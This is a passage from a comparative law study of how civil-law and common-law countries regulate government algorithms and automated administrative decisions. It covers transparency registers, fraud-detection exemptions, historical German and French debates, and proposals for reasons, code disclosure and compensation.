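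One particularly serious absence from the register was a machine-learning model that the Department for Work and Pensions used to look for fraud in requests for advance payments of Universal Credit. In February 2024 the department's own staff found that the model selected people unequally by age, disability, marital status and nationality. The model was not on the register when the public learned of this in December 2024, after the Public Law Project obtained the analysis through a freedom of information request.

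British policy is more open when an algorithm has security flaws. Pénicaud told French deputies that British officials prefer to fix the flaws rather than refuse to publish the algorithm (Assemblée nationale). The Spanish government took the opposite position for years in the BOSCO case.

### American inventories

US federal agencies have had to list their uses of AI since a presidential order of December 2020, and Congress put the requirement into law two years later. In December 2023 the Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, found that 20 of 23 agencies had reported about 1,200 current and planned uses, but 15 of them had submitted incomplete or inaccurate data. The combined list for 2024 contained more than 2,100 uses, and agencies classed 351 of them as affecting people's rights or safety.

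The Trump administration revoked much of its predecessor's AI policy but kept the agency AI inventories. Its April 2025 memorandum replaced the rights and safety categories with a single "high-impact" category and gave agencies a year to meet minimum standards for AI in that category. Agencies published their 2025 inventories in early 2026.

The Department of Homeland Security's list included Mobile Fortify, a face recognition app that immigration officers use in the field. According to the entry, Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) was already using the app but had not finished assessing its impact. This was not yet a breach, because the one-year deadline had not passed. But journalists and lawyers could now see from the department's own entry that the assessment was unfinished, which is more than the French duty to publish has usually achieved.

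The inventories cover only federal agencies, so they omit the systems in the American lawsuits discussed above, which a school district in Texas and the states of Arkansas, Idaho and Michigan ran. Some states now keep their own inventories, with mixed results. A 2023 California law required a list of "high-risk" automated systems in state government. In 2025 the news site CalMatters reported that nearly 200 state bodies had declared none, although the prison department scores inmates on their likelihood of reoffending. The bodies decided for themselves whether their systems were high-risk.

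A long list does not guarantee good systems either. The Dutch register contained 1,384 systems when Pénicaud testified, and she noted that the Netherlands had still had a new scandal over a predictive system. Agencies write their own register entries, and usually nobody checks whether they are accurate. *Algorithmic Transparency in the Public Sector* (2025), from the intergovernmental Global Partnership on AI, set out plans for case studies of three registers, with interviews to evaluate them. Until researchers complete more work of this kind, it remains unclear whether registers lead agencies to correct anything.

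### How fraud detection and policing escape

All these disclosure rules have exceptions for investigating offences, and the exceptions cover many of the systems that can harm people most:

- French authorities may withhold the notice, the published rules and the code if disclosure would hinder the search for offences "of any kind" or endanger public security.
- The British register follows the exemptions in freedom of information law, which include preventing and detecting crime.
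- The US inventories leave out the individual uses of the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies, and other agencies may keep sensitive uses off their public lists.
- The EU's AI Act sets up a public database of high-risk systems, but police, migration and border authorities will enter theirs in a section that the public cannot see.

Investigators need some secrecy. If a tax office announced that it audits restaurants only when they report card sales above 90% of turnover, dishonest owners would report 89%. German tax offices keep the criteria of their risk filters confidential for this reason.

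Risk scores also escape other rules. When a benefits agency uses a score only to choose whom to investigate, Germany's section 35a does not apply, and most French courts excuse a missing notice. A French agency can also refuse to explain how the score works by citing the need to detect fraud. An innocent household that inspectors visit three times may never receive a decision it could contest. Each rule has a reasonable explanation, but together they leave the household with almost no information.

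The exceptions to disclosure should therefore be narrower. Dishonest people could exploit a model's thresholds and weights, but they would gain little from learning that a system exists, which company built it or how often it is wrong. An agency could publish how many people its model flagged last year, how many of them had done nothing wrong, and how these figures differ by sex, disability or nationality. The British analysis of advance payments contained such information, and the department had it ten months before the public saw it.

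Authorities should also have to prove that disclosure would cause harm. The French commission on access to documents already requires this for computer security. According to the Défenseur des droits, it presumes no risk and expects specific evidence from the authority. For the family benefits model, the commission accepted that revealing the criteria would increase fraud. The fund has now published the criteria, and its 2026 overpayment figures will be the first real test of that prediction.

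## Is the dividing line really civil law against common law?

Compliance with disclosure rules does not track the divide between civil law and common law, since France's statute has achieved less than the American inventories. The divide does predict a good deal on some other questions.

### The case for the line

France, Germany, Italy and Spain have three things that England lacks: a general code of administrative procedure, specialised judges for disputes with the state, and a broad statutory duty to give reasons whose breach can invalidate a decision. The code sets the form of an administrative act, and the court examines the act largely through the reasons written in it. English judges instead built their law around the decision-maker's conduct. They ask whether an official acted fairly and reasonably, and they rely heavily on what the authority tells them once someone has sued.

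The divide between civil law and common law matters most to someone who wants compensation. All four continental countries have general liability rules that cover unlawful decisions, while English and Australian law give no general right to damages for them.

The divide between civil law and common law also affects how lawyers see discretion. Della Cananea points out that continental systems encourage authorities to structure their discretion through directives, while the English rule against fettering forbids an authority to decide once and for all how it will use a power it should exercise case by case. An English lawyer would therefore worry sooner about a program that scores grant applications with fixed weights. The contrast is smaller in practice, because English authorities may follow a policy if they remain open to exceptions, and German courts annul discretionary decisions that ignore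 the individual case.

The three features don't always occur together. The United States has had a general procedure act since 1946 but no separate administrative courts, and Spain's specialised judges belong to the ordinary judiciary.

### What the 2026 study found

In the concluding chapter of the 2026 study *Automated Administrative Decisions and Due Process*, Ferrari Zumbini finds a common set of safeguards across the eleven legal systems. People must be able to understand a decision, take part in the procedure, learn the reasons and contest the outcome. The authority must keep a record of what the software did and retain some human control over it. None of the systems exempts a decision from judicial review because a machine made it. The detailed rules differ widely, however, and she concludes that convergence and divergence coexist.

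Even if China accepts most of the same principles on paper, that is weak evidence of what an applicant can obtain there. China's 2021 data protection law lets people reject fully automated decisions, and it binds state bodies, but the study's Chinese report identified no citizen who had sued the government over an automated decision. In June 2022, officials in Henan province gave red Covid health codes to hundreds of people who planned to protest about a banking fraud, which stopped them from travelling. Some mid-level officials were disciplined, but no senior official was held responsible.

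The same problem affects the finding on statutory authorisation. Ferrari Zumbini and colleagues asked each expert whether the country had a general legal basis for public bodies to use algorithms or AI. Most answered no, and Ferrari Zumbini counts this as strong convergence across civil-law systems, common-law systems and China. But the lack of a general legal basis has opposite effects in different countries. A German authority without a specific provision may not fully automate a decision, while a British one may do so unless another rule forbids it.

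More specific questions divide the systems in ways that cut across the two traditions:

| Question | How the experts' answers divide the systems |
|---|---|
| How far has the administration automated its work? | Far: United States, Estonia, China. Moderately: United Kingdom, France, Italy, Spain, Netherlands. Little: Germany, Austria |
| What has mainly defined automated decisions in the absence of legislation? | Court rulings and official bodies' opinions: France, Italy. Official guidance: United Kingdom, Netherlands |
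| Could a bus passenger take the city's new route map to court? | Probably: France, Italy, Netherlands, United Kingdom, United States. Hardly or not at all: Germany, Austria, Spain, Estonia, China |
| Could an association of unemployed people take part in a lawsuit over a fraud program? | Probably: Spain, Austria, Netherlands, Italy, United States. Probably not: France, Germany, United Kingdom, Estonia, China |

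The first row is the least reliable because Ferrari Zumbini sorted the countries using the experts' descriptions rather than counts of decisions. The second row is surprising because one would expect judges to do more in the common-law country and less in France and Italy.

Della Cananea sorts the answers about Mrs Fritz, the passenger whose bus stop was moved, into an English, a French and a German model. The English model relies mainly on unwritten principles of fair procedure. The French model relies on the annulment action, and Italian and Dutch courts take a similar approach. The German model relies on planning statutes, and Austrian law is close to it. American law shares features with both the German and the Dutch answers, while Spain and Estonia fit none of the three models. Della Cananea also sees some similarity between the English and French answers, so a simple division between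 England and the Continent does not fit this case.

### Disagreements inside each tradition

Germany and Italy both have codes and administrative courts, but they differ on whether a statute must authorise software to make decisions. Italian scholars also disagree about this. Law 241/1990 directs public bodies to work with automated tools. Galetta and Pinotti (2023) accept it as a basis for using software within a procedure, because public bodies may organise their own internal work, but not for letting software take the final decision. On that view, Italian law is much closer to German law than the Council of State's rulings suggest.

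Italian legislation has moved the same way. Galetta and D'Ancona note that a 2016 reform repealed an earlier rule providing for automated systems in public decisions. They read the digital administration code as treating technology as an aid to human officials, an approach the 2025 AI law confirms.

The Netherlands is a civil-law country with a general procedure act, yet it leaves the choice to automate to each authority unless a statute provides otherwise. This is closer to the British position than to the German one. Estonia automates extensively but has a restriction similar to Germany's. *Case 1 Denial of a Bonus* (Nyman-Metcalf, 2026) reports that Estonian law does not allow AI to take decisions where the authority has discretion, and that claimants in several disputes over tree-felling permits objected that AI had done so.

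An American claimant can sometimes overcome secrecy more easily than a French one. The French expert expected the authorities to rely on the exception for the search for offences to refuse the source code to someone wrongly accused because of a tax or benefit fraud program. In *K.W. v. Armstrong*, the court relied on due process to make Idaho disclose its formula for care budgets. According to De Bellis, the court also required the state to make sure that participants had a representative to help them challenge the results.

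The two situations are not quite alike. Idaho's tool cut people's budgets directly. De Bellis thinks an American court would be less likely to find a breach if a program only flagged people and let them send in documents. Due process also does not always lead to disclosure, since Houston's teachers never saw the formula behind their scores.

De Bellis concludes more generally that courts in both traditions have widened access by reasoning from general principles, and she names the American, Italian and Dutch courts. Access legislation usually lists exceptions, and most of the lists include fraud detection and policing. Judge-made transparency may therefore reach further into those fields than a detailed statute does. Italy shows that this is not unique to the common law, although De Bellis notes that the leading Italian cases did not involve fraud.

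The study finds a clearer split over reasons given late. Ferrari Zumbini writes that English law, and to some extent American law, lets an authority add reasons during a lawsuit, whereas an Italian or Spanish court would still annul the decision. That may describe how the experts answered, but the leading rules do not divide so neatly, since German law also accepts late reasons, and *Ermakov* and *Chenery* restrict them in England and the United States.

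### Other explanations

The seven continental countries in the study all belong to the EU. They share the GDPR as well as a legal tradition, so their similarities could come from either. The Dutch scholar Rob Widdershoven, whom della Cananea cites, distinguishes convergence that happens naturally from convergence that the EU imposes.

The hypothetical cases offer a rough test. The GDPR applies to the case of Caio, the teacher assigned to a distant school, and the EU countries mostly agreed that he could find out how the software had ranked him. It does not apply to Mrs Fritz's case about the bus map, where the same countries gave very different answers. Part of this difference is because Caio had a personal stake that Mrs Fritz lacked.

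Britain provides better evidence, because it dropped the EU's general prohibition on solely automated decisions a few years after leaving. Its common-law tradition did not change in that time, so EU law had probably kept the prohibition in place.

The European Convention on Human Rights also connects Britain to its neighbours. The British expert relied on it in the fraud and policing cases, and the Dutch expert relied on it in the policing case. In actual litigation, an English court applied the Convention's article on private life to facial recognition, and a Dutch court applied it to the SyRI risk model. The common law still fills gaps in the Convention. Tattoos may not count as a protected characteristic there, but the banned football fan could cite a 1926 English case, *Short v Poole Corporation*, in which a judge gave dismissing a teacher for her red hair as an example of unreasonableness.

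Some of the sharpest contrasts are between parts of the same country, such as Bavaria and the German states that copied the federal bar on automating discretion, or Galicia and Aragon in Spain. Federalism explains why there are so many different rules, but not why a particular government chose its rule.

Ferrari Zumbini treats the United States as an experiment in the effect of political choice, because its AI policy changed within a year while its legal tradition stayed the same. The Biden administration's memorandum required agencies to tell people about the use of AI. The Trump administration's 2025 memorandum requires them to report it to the president's budget office, but not to notify the person concerned. She says the new policy radically reduced human oversight, which overstates the change, since the memorandum still asks for human review when agencies use high-impact AI. The Constitution's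 due process guarantee and the Administrative Procedure Act also stayed in force, and protections like these, which courts enforce, take much longer to change than disclosure policy.

Countries differ in who writes the government's software. French administrations mostly design their own large systems, such as those for income tax and family benefits. British departments buy almost all of their AI from private companies, and Dutch local authorities outsource much of theirs because they lack the expertise. Disputes over trade secrets are more likely where a company owns the code, and Conticelli finds that the legal systems still differ over how to weigh transparency against a private developer's intellectual property.

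Many of the rules in this comparison would still be untested if teachers' unions, Civio and similar groups had not sued. The strength of these groups explains where court rulings exist better than how the courts ruled. The teachers' union in Rome won access to the program it challenged, and the one in Houston did not.

EU law, political choice and litigation together explain more about disputes over how software works than the line between civil and common law does. That line still explains much about which court people go to and whether they can claim damages.

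### Can administrative laws be compared at all?

Della Cananea describes two schools of thought. The first holds that each state's administrative law is a product of its own history and institutions, so comparison makes sense only among similar countries, such as those with an English heritage. This school includes Dicey, who objected that the French system took the state out of the ordinary courts, and Della Cananea counts Peter Cane among his modern successors. Cane's *Controlling Administrative Power* (2016), which Paul Craig criticised in a review, compares England, the United States and Australia and traces their differences largely to how each country distributes political power. The book also counts against a simple division between civil law and common law, because it shows three common-law countries controlling their officials in different ways.

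The second school runs from Alexis de Tocqueville through the French jurist Jean Rivero, who taught comparative administrative law in the 1950s, to Sabino Cassese in Italy and Jürgen Schwarze in Germany. In their view, administrative law has spread through very different political systems because any state that acts in the public interest needs powers and duties that private persons don't have.

Dicey's followers concentrate on judicial review and the liability of officials, where countries differ most. Their opponents stress legislation on procedure and fundamental rights, where countries have grown more alike. The choice of what to compare matters for software too. The traditions will look far apart if the comparison is about who pays for a wrongful debt notice, and closer if it is about the duty to explain the notice.

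Della Cananea does not take sides but asks whether AI is an easy or a hard test for the idea of shared principles. It could be easy because every state faces the same technology and both the EU and the Council of Europe have set standards, or hard because officials and judges approach new problems with old theories. If it is an easy test, agreement about AI would be weak evidence of shared principles in the rest of administrative law.

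Hofmann's reason to compare is more modest: each legal system is a laboratory whose solutions others can study, whether or not the systems share a common nature. He suggests comparing the rules on the data an AI system uses, its programming, the decision in the individual case and the transfer of public tasks to private companies. A German lawmaker could learn from the Austrian two-week objection without first settling the argument between Dicey and Rivero.

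### How reliable are the predictions?

Few court rulings existed, so the experts sometimes had to reason by analogy. Nyman-Metcalf, for example, used tree-felling permits to predict the outcome of a restaurant bonus case. The expert on the EU had to adapt the tax case because the EU does not collect income tax from individuals.

The Spanish report dates from the end of 2024 and, by della Cananea's account, favoured giving Caio access even though Civio had already lost twice in court. In September 2025 the Tribunal Supremo ordered the release of BOSCO's code, which is consistent with that forecast. The French answer on associations looks weaker because it assumes that only the individual concerned may ask for information about an algorithm. That is true of the personal explanation, but French law lets anyone request administrative documents, including source code, and fifteen organisations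 are suing the family benefits fund over its whole scoring system.

Most of the national reports are also out of date, because the researchers updated only the Italian and American ones. The others predate the British act of 2025, Bavaria's new law and the Austrian reform, so the study compares the law of some countries at different dates.

The design probably favours agreement, because a case that has to be possible in all eleven systems cannot be a dispute that only one tradition produces. The researchers were also looking for a common core, and Ferrari Zumbini writes at the outset that earlier research had already shown that the distinction between civil law and common law is of little use for explaining European administrative law.

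The sample makes that claim hard to check. Only two of the eleven systems, the British and the American, are common-law systems, and neither country is in the EU. Including Ireland, a common-law country that applies the GDPR, would have helped separate the influence of EU law from that of legal tradition.

### Twelve more countries

A companion study covers Albania, Bulgaria, Croatia, the Czech Republic, Hungary, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland, Romania, Serbia, Slovenia and Turkey. None is a common-law country, and all twelve rely on general administrative procedure legislation. If codification determined how countries regulate software, their rules should be much alike.

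Civil law countries do not all regulate automated decisions in the same way, according to Ferrari Zumbini and Conticelli (2025), who cover twelve countries in *The Law of the Algorithmic State in Central and Eastern Europe*. Latvia amended its procedure law to allow fully automated decisions only where the authority has no discretion, and it requires authorities to tell people when a decision was automated. Croatia adapted its procedure act in 2021, while Bulgaria, Romania and Serbia have not changed theirs. Some of the twelve rely on the absence of a prohibition, as Britain does. Ferrari Zumbini and Conticelli attribute the differences mainly to technological progress and to EU membership or the prospect of it. Albania, for example, has aligned its privacy rules with the GDPR to join the EU. They also mention political stability and the threat of cyberattacks.

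None of the twelve countries has a provision expressly granting access to the code of a public algorithm. This more likely reflects a lack of lawsuits than an eastern European preference for secrecy. Italy had no such provision in 2017 either, when the tribunal in Rome applied the ordinary right of access to documents to the education ministry's software. The twelve countries have very few court rulings on automated decisions, and some have none, so in most of them nobody has yet asked a judge to do the same.

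## What has the English-language debate missed, and what could it borrow?

Most of the rulings, statutes and commentaries in this comparison exist only in French, German, Italian or Spanish. English-speaking lawyers and policy researchers may therefore be working on problems that administrative lawyers elsewhere have argued over for decades. Nobody appears to have measured how often this happens.

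### What the counts cover

*Whose fairness?* (Shrestha, Gautam and colleagues, 2026) examined 692 papers on bias in AI and found that researchers in the United States had led 48.7% of them. For papers on general definitions of fairness, which other researchers then apply to fields such as health care, the US share was 58.3% and the German share 7.2%.

*WEIRD FAccTs* (Septiandri, Constantinides and colleagues, 2023) examined 128 papers from the leading conference on fairness, accountability and transparency in computing to see whose data they used. Of these, 84% relied only on people from Western countries, and 63% only on Americans. Thirteen papers used a dataset of 1,000 German borrowers, which a researcher can use to test a fairness metric without knowing anything about German law.

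Policy documents are more evenly spread than research on AI governance. *Artificial Intelligence* (2019), a survey of ethics guidelines, lists 20 from the United States, 19 from EU institutions and member states, and 14 from the United Kingdom, which it counts separately. The United States and China lead in the research, according to *AI Governance in the Context of the EU AI Act* (2025).

None of these counts covers administrative law, and they record countries rather than languages. *15 Years of Algorithmic Fairness* (Lenders and Oloo, 2024) included legal scholarship among the 1,570 papers it reviewed, and found an overwhelming focus on North America and Europe. But it excluded everything not in English, so it cannot show what it missed in other languages.

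The closest data for public law are on constitutional law. Kinoshita (2026), in *Language Barriers in the Global Constitutional Dialogue*, counted 417 contributors to that field's leading international journal between 2021 and 2023. About 40% came from six mainly English-speaking countries. Germany supplied 38, more than Australia's 29, while Italy supplied 21, Spain 18, Japan two and South Korea none. Kinoshita gives no figure for France. Continental public lawyers do publish in English, at least on constitutions, but we can't tell from these figures whether anyone who designs AI policy reads them.

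### Examples on both sides

Ferrari Zumbini thinks that comparative scholars have neglected automated administrative decisions, because most studies are in national languages and deal with domestic law. Infantino and Bussani (2025), who supervised the companion study of twelve countries, instead say that the debate in English underrates the state as a developer of technology and seldom looks beyond the United States, western Europe and north-east Asia.

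*Combatting the Code*, a recent book comparing the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia, fits Ferrari Zumbini's description better. Its opening chapter, *Technology and Public Law* (Ng, 2025), assesses government automation against values such as transparency and rationality. According to *Struggling to combat the code* (Sinclair, 2025), Ng covers rationality review, discrimination, freedom of information and data protection. Ng wants Australia to follow Britain and Europe, above all on privacy. The argument therefore draws on European law mainly for data protection, although the French duty to explain an algorithm and the German rule on statutory permission belong to administrative law.

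The same thing happens in reform debates. When the Law Commission was considering a project on automated decisions in England and Wales, the law firm Burges Salmon's *Automated decision making by public bodies* gave two examples of foreign legislation, Canada's directive and New Zealand's Algorithm Charter. The directive is an instruction to federal departments and the charter is a voluntary commitment, so neither is an act of parliament. France and Germany already had statutes on the subject.

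There is plenty of evidence that the English-language debate has engaged with continental law. Lilian Edwards and Michael Veale, who work on technology law in Britain, explained the French duties in an English article in 2018. *The Use of Algorithms within Administrative Procedures* compares French, Spanish and Italian law in English. *US Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2022 vs. The EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) considers what the American bill and the European regulation could learn from each other. Lenders and Oloo describe an American proposal to reform consumer credit law on the model of the GDPR. The American blog Notice & Comment has listed a comparison of automated decisions in Europe and the United States by three of the Italian researchers who worked on the 2026 study.

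Continental scholars also borrow from British and American work. Wolswinkel's survey of 24 European states for the Council of Europe took many of its legal questions from British and American authors. Boix Palop, who wants Spain to treat programs as regulations, cites the American scholar Lawrence Lessig, known for the idea that computer code can regulate people as law does. His call for "technological due process" echoes a 2008 article by another American, Danielle Citron.

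English-speaking specialists therefore know the EU's regulations well but are much less likely to know the national administrative law and the older arguments behind them.

### German lawyers and machines, 1959 to 1966

The constitution of the German city-state of Bremen has stated since 1947 that "Man outranks technology and machines" (quoted in Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer). Legal scholars had started asking for rules before German authorities began to automate high-volume routine work in finance, welfare and personnel in the 1960s.

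Karl Zeidler's *Über die Technisierung der Verwaltung* ("On the Mechanisation of Administration", 1959) asked what legal status a machine's output has. He divided a machine-made decision into a legal part and a technical part, and called the technical part a *Verwaltungsfabrikat*, roughly a product manufactured by the administration. This raised the possibility that the rules for officials' decisions would not fully apply to the technical part.

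Hans Peter Bull rejected the division in *Verwaltung durch Maschinen* ("Administration by Machines", 1964). He argued that the whole decision belongs to the authority because it programmed the machine in advance. German law has in effect adopted this view. The 1976 procedure act treats notices that authorities produce with automatic equipment as administrative acts, with a few exemptions.

Bull's argument also answers the worry that *Pintarich* raised in Australia more than fifty years later, that a person refused by software might have no decision to challenge. The human choice required by law can come earlier, when the authority adopts the program.

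The best-known of the three authors, Niklas Luhmann, was a civil servant who later became one of Germany's leading sociologists. According to the foreword to his *Recht und Automation in der öffentlichen Verwaltung* ("Law and Automation in Public Administration", 1966), the project began as a study of costs, suggested by someone who suspected that automation could not yet pay for itself. Luhmann soon moved on to how automation would affect administration in general. He described many legal rules as conditional programs, which require an office to take a certain decision if certain facts are present. An official and a computer can both follow such a rule. English readers can now find long quotations from the book in the chapter *Luhmann, on Algorithms, in 1966*.

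These writers had rule-based programs in mind. Bull's argument is harder to apply to a learned model, because nobody at the authority wrote the rules it follows. But the authority still chose the training data, approved the model and decided what would follow from its scores, and a court could hold it responsible on that basis.

The German debate also fed into data protection. Early advocates of data protection worried about individual privacy, but they also feared that computers would shift power between parliament, government and the courts. Bull became West Germany's first federal data protection commissioner in 1978.

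### The French act of 1978

In March 1974 *Le Monde* revealed a government plan, known as SAFARI, to link public files on everyone in France through a single identification number. The outcry led to an official commission and then to the data protection act of 6 January 1978.

The act forbade courts to use an automated profile of a person as a basis for any decision that involved judging that person's behaviour. Authorities and private companies could use a profile, but not as the only basis for such a decision. People also gained the right to know and dispute the reasoning behind automated processing when its results were used against them.

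The EU's 1995 data protection directive extended a similar limit to all member states, and the United Kingdom enacted it in its Data Protection Act 1998. Article 22 of the GDPR replaced that provision of the directive in 2018. Infantino and Bussani describe Canada's 2019 directive on automated decisions as modelled on the GDPR. A rule that French deputies wrote in response to a scandal over linked files has therefore shaped law in two English-speaking countries.

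Its main weakness is just as old. The 1978 act restricted profiles only when they were the sole basis of an administrative decision, so an authority could avoid the limit by involving an official. European courts were still trying to close that gap in 2023, when the Court of Justice decided *SCHUFA*.

### Can a country borrow another's law?

A legal transplant is a rule that one country adopts from another, and lawyers disagree about whether transplants work. Alan Watson, a Scottish legal historian, argued in *Legal Transplants* (1974) that borrowing is the main source of legal change, and that lawmakers can borrow a rule successfully while knowing little about the society it comes from. His chief example was the spread of Roman law. Pierre Legrand replied in 1997 that transplants are impossible, because a rule gets its meaning from the way local lawyers think and another country can adopt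 only its words.

Otto Kahn-Freund, a labour lawyer who had fled Germany for England, took a position between these in a lecture published in 1974. He compared some rules to a carburettor, which a mechanic can fit to another car, and others to a kidney, which the new body may reject. He thought rules about institutions and procedure were the hardest to move, because they distribute power.

The ombudsman is a procedural institution that did move between legal systems. Sweden created the office in 1809, and Britain adopted a version in 1967. The British version works, though differently from the original. People had to send their complaints through a member of parliament, because MPs did not want to be bypassed.

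Article 22 of the GDPR has been less successful in Britain. Sinclair knows of no British court decision in which a claimant relied on it successfully, but it has led to important rulings in Luxembourg and Vienna. Weak enforcement is a simpler explanation than the one Legrand might give, that English lawyers never absorbed the rule. A borrowed rule also needs someone able and willing to apply it, and in 2024–25, according to Sinclair, the British data protection regulator issued two fines under the GDPR and no enforcement notices, while the German and Spanish regulators each issued more than 200 fines.

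### Reasons as a condition of validity

English authorities can refuse many applications without giving reasons, unless a statute requires them or a judge decides that fairness does. A general duty to give reasons would fill that gap, especially if courts could strike down a decision for lacking them, as they can on the Continent. Galetta and Hofmann, in *Evolving AI-based Automation*, call for detailed reasons about the information and data behind a decision, because nobody can review the decision properly without them.

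Giving reasons would also help with a problem Sinclair identifies. When a department says that an official meaningfully checked the software's result, the claimant can hardly disprove it, because the department holds the evidence. A letter that had to state the facts and the rule would at least show what the official was supposed to have checked.

Benefit claimants in Britain can already ask for a written statement of reasons, and American agencies must briefly explain why they deny a written application. The best English argument against going further comes from a 1993 case in which a dental school challenged a poor research rating. The judge, Stephen Sedley, observed that a duty to give reasons can burden officials, force them to put inexpressible judgments into words, and invite disappointed people to search the text for mistakes.

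Software has weakened the argument that giving reasons is a burden, because a rule-based program can print its reasons with almost no extra work. The argument that some judgments can't be put into words now applies to learned models, and it is a good reason not to base a decision on a score alone. Endless lawsuits over wording are still a danger, which continental courts limit with harmless-error rules.

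The duty works only if ordinary people can afford to enforce it in court. An applicant will not bring a High Court case over a missing explanation, but Britain's specialist tribunals hear small disputes cheaply. Parliament could let them send unexplained automated refusals back for an official to decide. This is the easiest continental idea to adopt and probably the most useful.

### Code as a public document

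Anyone in Britain or the United States can already ask for government software under freedom of information law, but exemptions can block disclosure. The Home Office uses a machine-learning tool to choose which couples to investigate for sham marriages. It refused the Public Law Project's request for the tool's criteria, and two tribunals upheld the refusal. Sinclair reports that departments often refuse such requests by arguing that disclosure would prejudice crime prevention or immigration control.

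Copying the French statute would probably not have helped, because France has a similar exception for detecting offences. The Spanish BOSCO judgment is more useful, because the judges did not accept a general fear of hackers as a reason for secrecy. A British or American legislature could write that into law by requiring specific evidence of harm before an authority withholds the code of a program that only applies published rules.

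In France and Spain, this right depends partly on the state's ownership of its software. When a British department buys a system from a private company, it may not have the code to disclose. The Italian Council of State's view is that a company supplying software for public decisions accepts transparency. Purchasing contracts could include that condition without a new statute.

The strongest objection is that the code of a learned model explains very little. Contracts should therefore also give courts and auditors the right to run the system on test cases.

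### Programs adopted like regulations

If an authority had to adopt a program the way it adopts a regulation, people could comment on the program's rules before they affected anyone. American law has come closest to this. In the Arkansas care case, the state had to stop using its formula because it had not announced it properly. English law has a weaker rule. In *Lumba* (2011), the Supreme Court held that the Home Office had acted unlawfully by detaining foreign prisoners under a secret policy that contradicted its published one.

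Software changes too often for the full procedure. An authority may correct its benefits software every few weeks and could not consult the public each time. Boix Palop himself accepts that lawmakers would have to adapt the procedure, especially for models that learn.

Spain once had a lighter version in its 1992 procedure act, which required the competent body to approve the programs that authorities used in exercising their powers and to publicise the programs' characteristics. In 2007 a new statute replaced this with a duty to name the bodies responsible for each system. *The Use of Algorithms within Administrative Procedures* treats the change as deregulation meant to make automation easier.

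The 1992 rule would be a better model for Britain than Boix Palop's full proposal. Departments already describe their tools in the government's transparency register, which has more than 100 entries, according to Tomlinson and McGurk. Parliament would need to add a requirement that a named official approve each program, and a penalty, such as barring departments from relying on unapproved programs. Approval should cover only changes that could alter someone's result. Without a penalty, departments would probably ignore the rule, as most French authorities have ignored their duty to publish.

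### A statute before software decides

English law does not settle when an authority may let software exercise a power that Parliament gave to a minister. Since the *Carltona* case in 1943, civil servants have been able to decide in a minister's name, but judges developed that rule for human decision-makers. The Law Commission regards the question as unanswered and thinks judicial review is not well suited to automated decisions, according to SCL's *Law Commission announces fourteenth programme of reform*. The Commission's *14th programme of Law Reform* (2025) includes a project on the subject.

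Continental legislatures have taken two very different approaches. Sweden's 2017 procedure act says that one official, several officials together or an automated process may take a decision. Similar wording would remove the English doubt, but it would not protect the people affected. Germany's section 35a requires lawmakers to consider each kind of decision. Galetta and Hofmann go further, wanting the legal basis to describe in some detail what the system can do. They argue that software contains choices about how to interpret the law even when the decision looks mechanical, so lawmakers cannot avoid the issue by automating only simple cases.

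The German approach relies on a constitutional court that can reject a statute for being too vague. British judges cannot strike down an act of parliament, so a minister could obtain a clause as broad as the one Australia had during Robodebt. A borrowed rule would have to require the authorising provision to specify the decision, the data and the method of calculation.

The main objection to requiring parliament to authorise automated systems is delay. In Norway, software already handles more than 70% of applications to the state student loan fund, Galetta and Hofmann report, and few people would want each such program to wait for parliament. Ministers could authorise routine systems by secondary legislation, as Austria now allows. There is time to consider this, as the Law Commission is still weighing a general framework against separate reforms for particular fields. New Zealand began a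 review in April 2026 because it has no overarching law on automated decisions, according to the New Zealand Law Commission's *Law Commission to review automated decision-making by government* (2026).

### An action against the system itself

France lets associations attack a scoring system as a whole, without first finding someone who can prove that a score harmed them. English judicial review comes close, since charities can often sue, but the deadline is short and losing can be expensive. In a 2021 case about the disclosure of sex offenders' records, the Supreme Court also held that a policy is unlawful if it directs officials to break the law, but not merely because they might make mistakes in applying it.

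That test may suit rule-based programs, where a wrong condition in the code amounts to an instruction to act unlawfully. It suits learned models badly, because a model can wrongly flag one innocent person in five without containing such an instruction.

Two parts of French procedure would help. A request to repeal an unlawful regulation gets around the deadline for challenging it, and French judges may treat a serious allegation as proved if the authority withholds documents. The second suits judges who direct the investigation themselves, which English judges usually leave to the parties. But English judges have a similar power to draw conclusions from a breach of the duty of candour.

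In the United States, the obstacle is the constitutional requirement of a concrete injury, which Congress cannot remove. This requirement binds only the federal courts, so a state legislature could let associations challenge state systems in the state's own courts.

Critics can fairly object that judges would review programs in the abstract, without a real person's file to show how they work. The action is also slow. The French family-benefits case began in October 2024, and the fund replaced the model before any ruling.

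### Compensation for unlawful decisions

English law gives no general right to damages for an unlawful decision. In 2008 the Law Commission proposed a limited right for claimants who could show serious fault by a public body. Government departments opposed the proposal, and the commission dropped it in 2010. The US government is liable for its employees' negligence under a 1946 act, but not for decisions that involve policy discretion.

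The opponents' best argument is that compensation comes out of the same budgets as services, and that officials who fear lawsuits become too cautious. Continental systems limit the cost through conditions such as fault, short time limits and direct loss, which judges have refined over more than a century. Copying the general principle without those conditions would be risky.

West Germany's short-lived State Liability Act of 1981 offers a narrower model. It made the state liable when a technical device failed while exercising public power in place of officials. The UK Parliament or a US state could adopt a similar rule for financial loss caused by a program that misapplies the law. The rule would not apply to policy choices, but it would have covered much of the harm from Robodebt and from Michigan's fraud accusations. Governments paid in both cases, but only after years of litigation.

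### What the Continent could borrow

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, in force since 2019, requires federal departments to assess an automated system before using it and to publish the result. Officials answer a questionnaire about the decision, the data and the people affected, and their answers place the system in one of four impact levels. Higher levels bring stricter duties, including outside review, fuller explanations and, at the top two levels, a final decision by a human.

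The EU's GDPR requires an impact assessment for risky uses of personal data, and its AI Act requires public bodies to assess how high-risk AI affects fundamental rights. In 2022 the European Law Institute, an association of lawyers and scholars, published model rules for assessing public bodies' decision-making systems. But Boix Palop finds the AI Act too close to product safety law and too narrow in scope. Citing research led by Lucía Martínez Garay, he notes that it does not apply to the current versions of two important Spanish tools: VioGén, which estimates the danger to victims of domestic violence, and RisCanvi, which estimates the risk that Catalan prisoners will reoffend. The Canadian directive covers rule-based programs as well as machine-learning models, so a system like BOSCO would need an assessment in Canada.

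Like many internal rules, the directive is weakly enforced. In 2024 a university database listed about 300 automated tools in the Canadian government. The directive does not cover all of them, but departments had published fewer than 20 assessments. A continental legislature could adopt the questionnaire and add a penalty like the one France imposes when a fully automated decision lacks the required notice.

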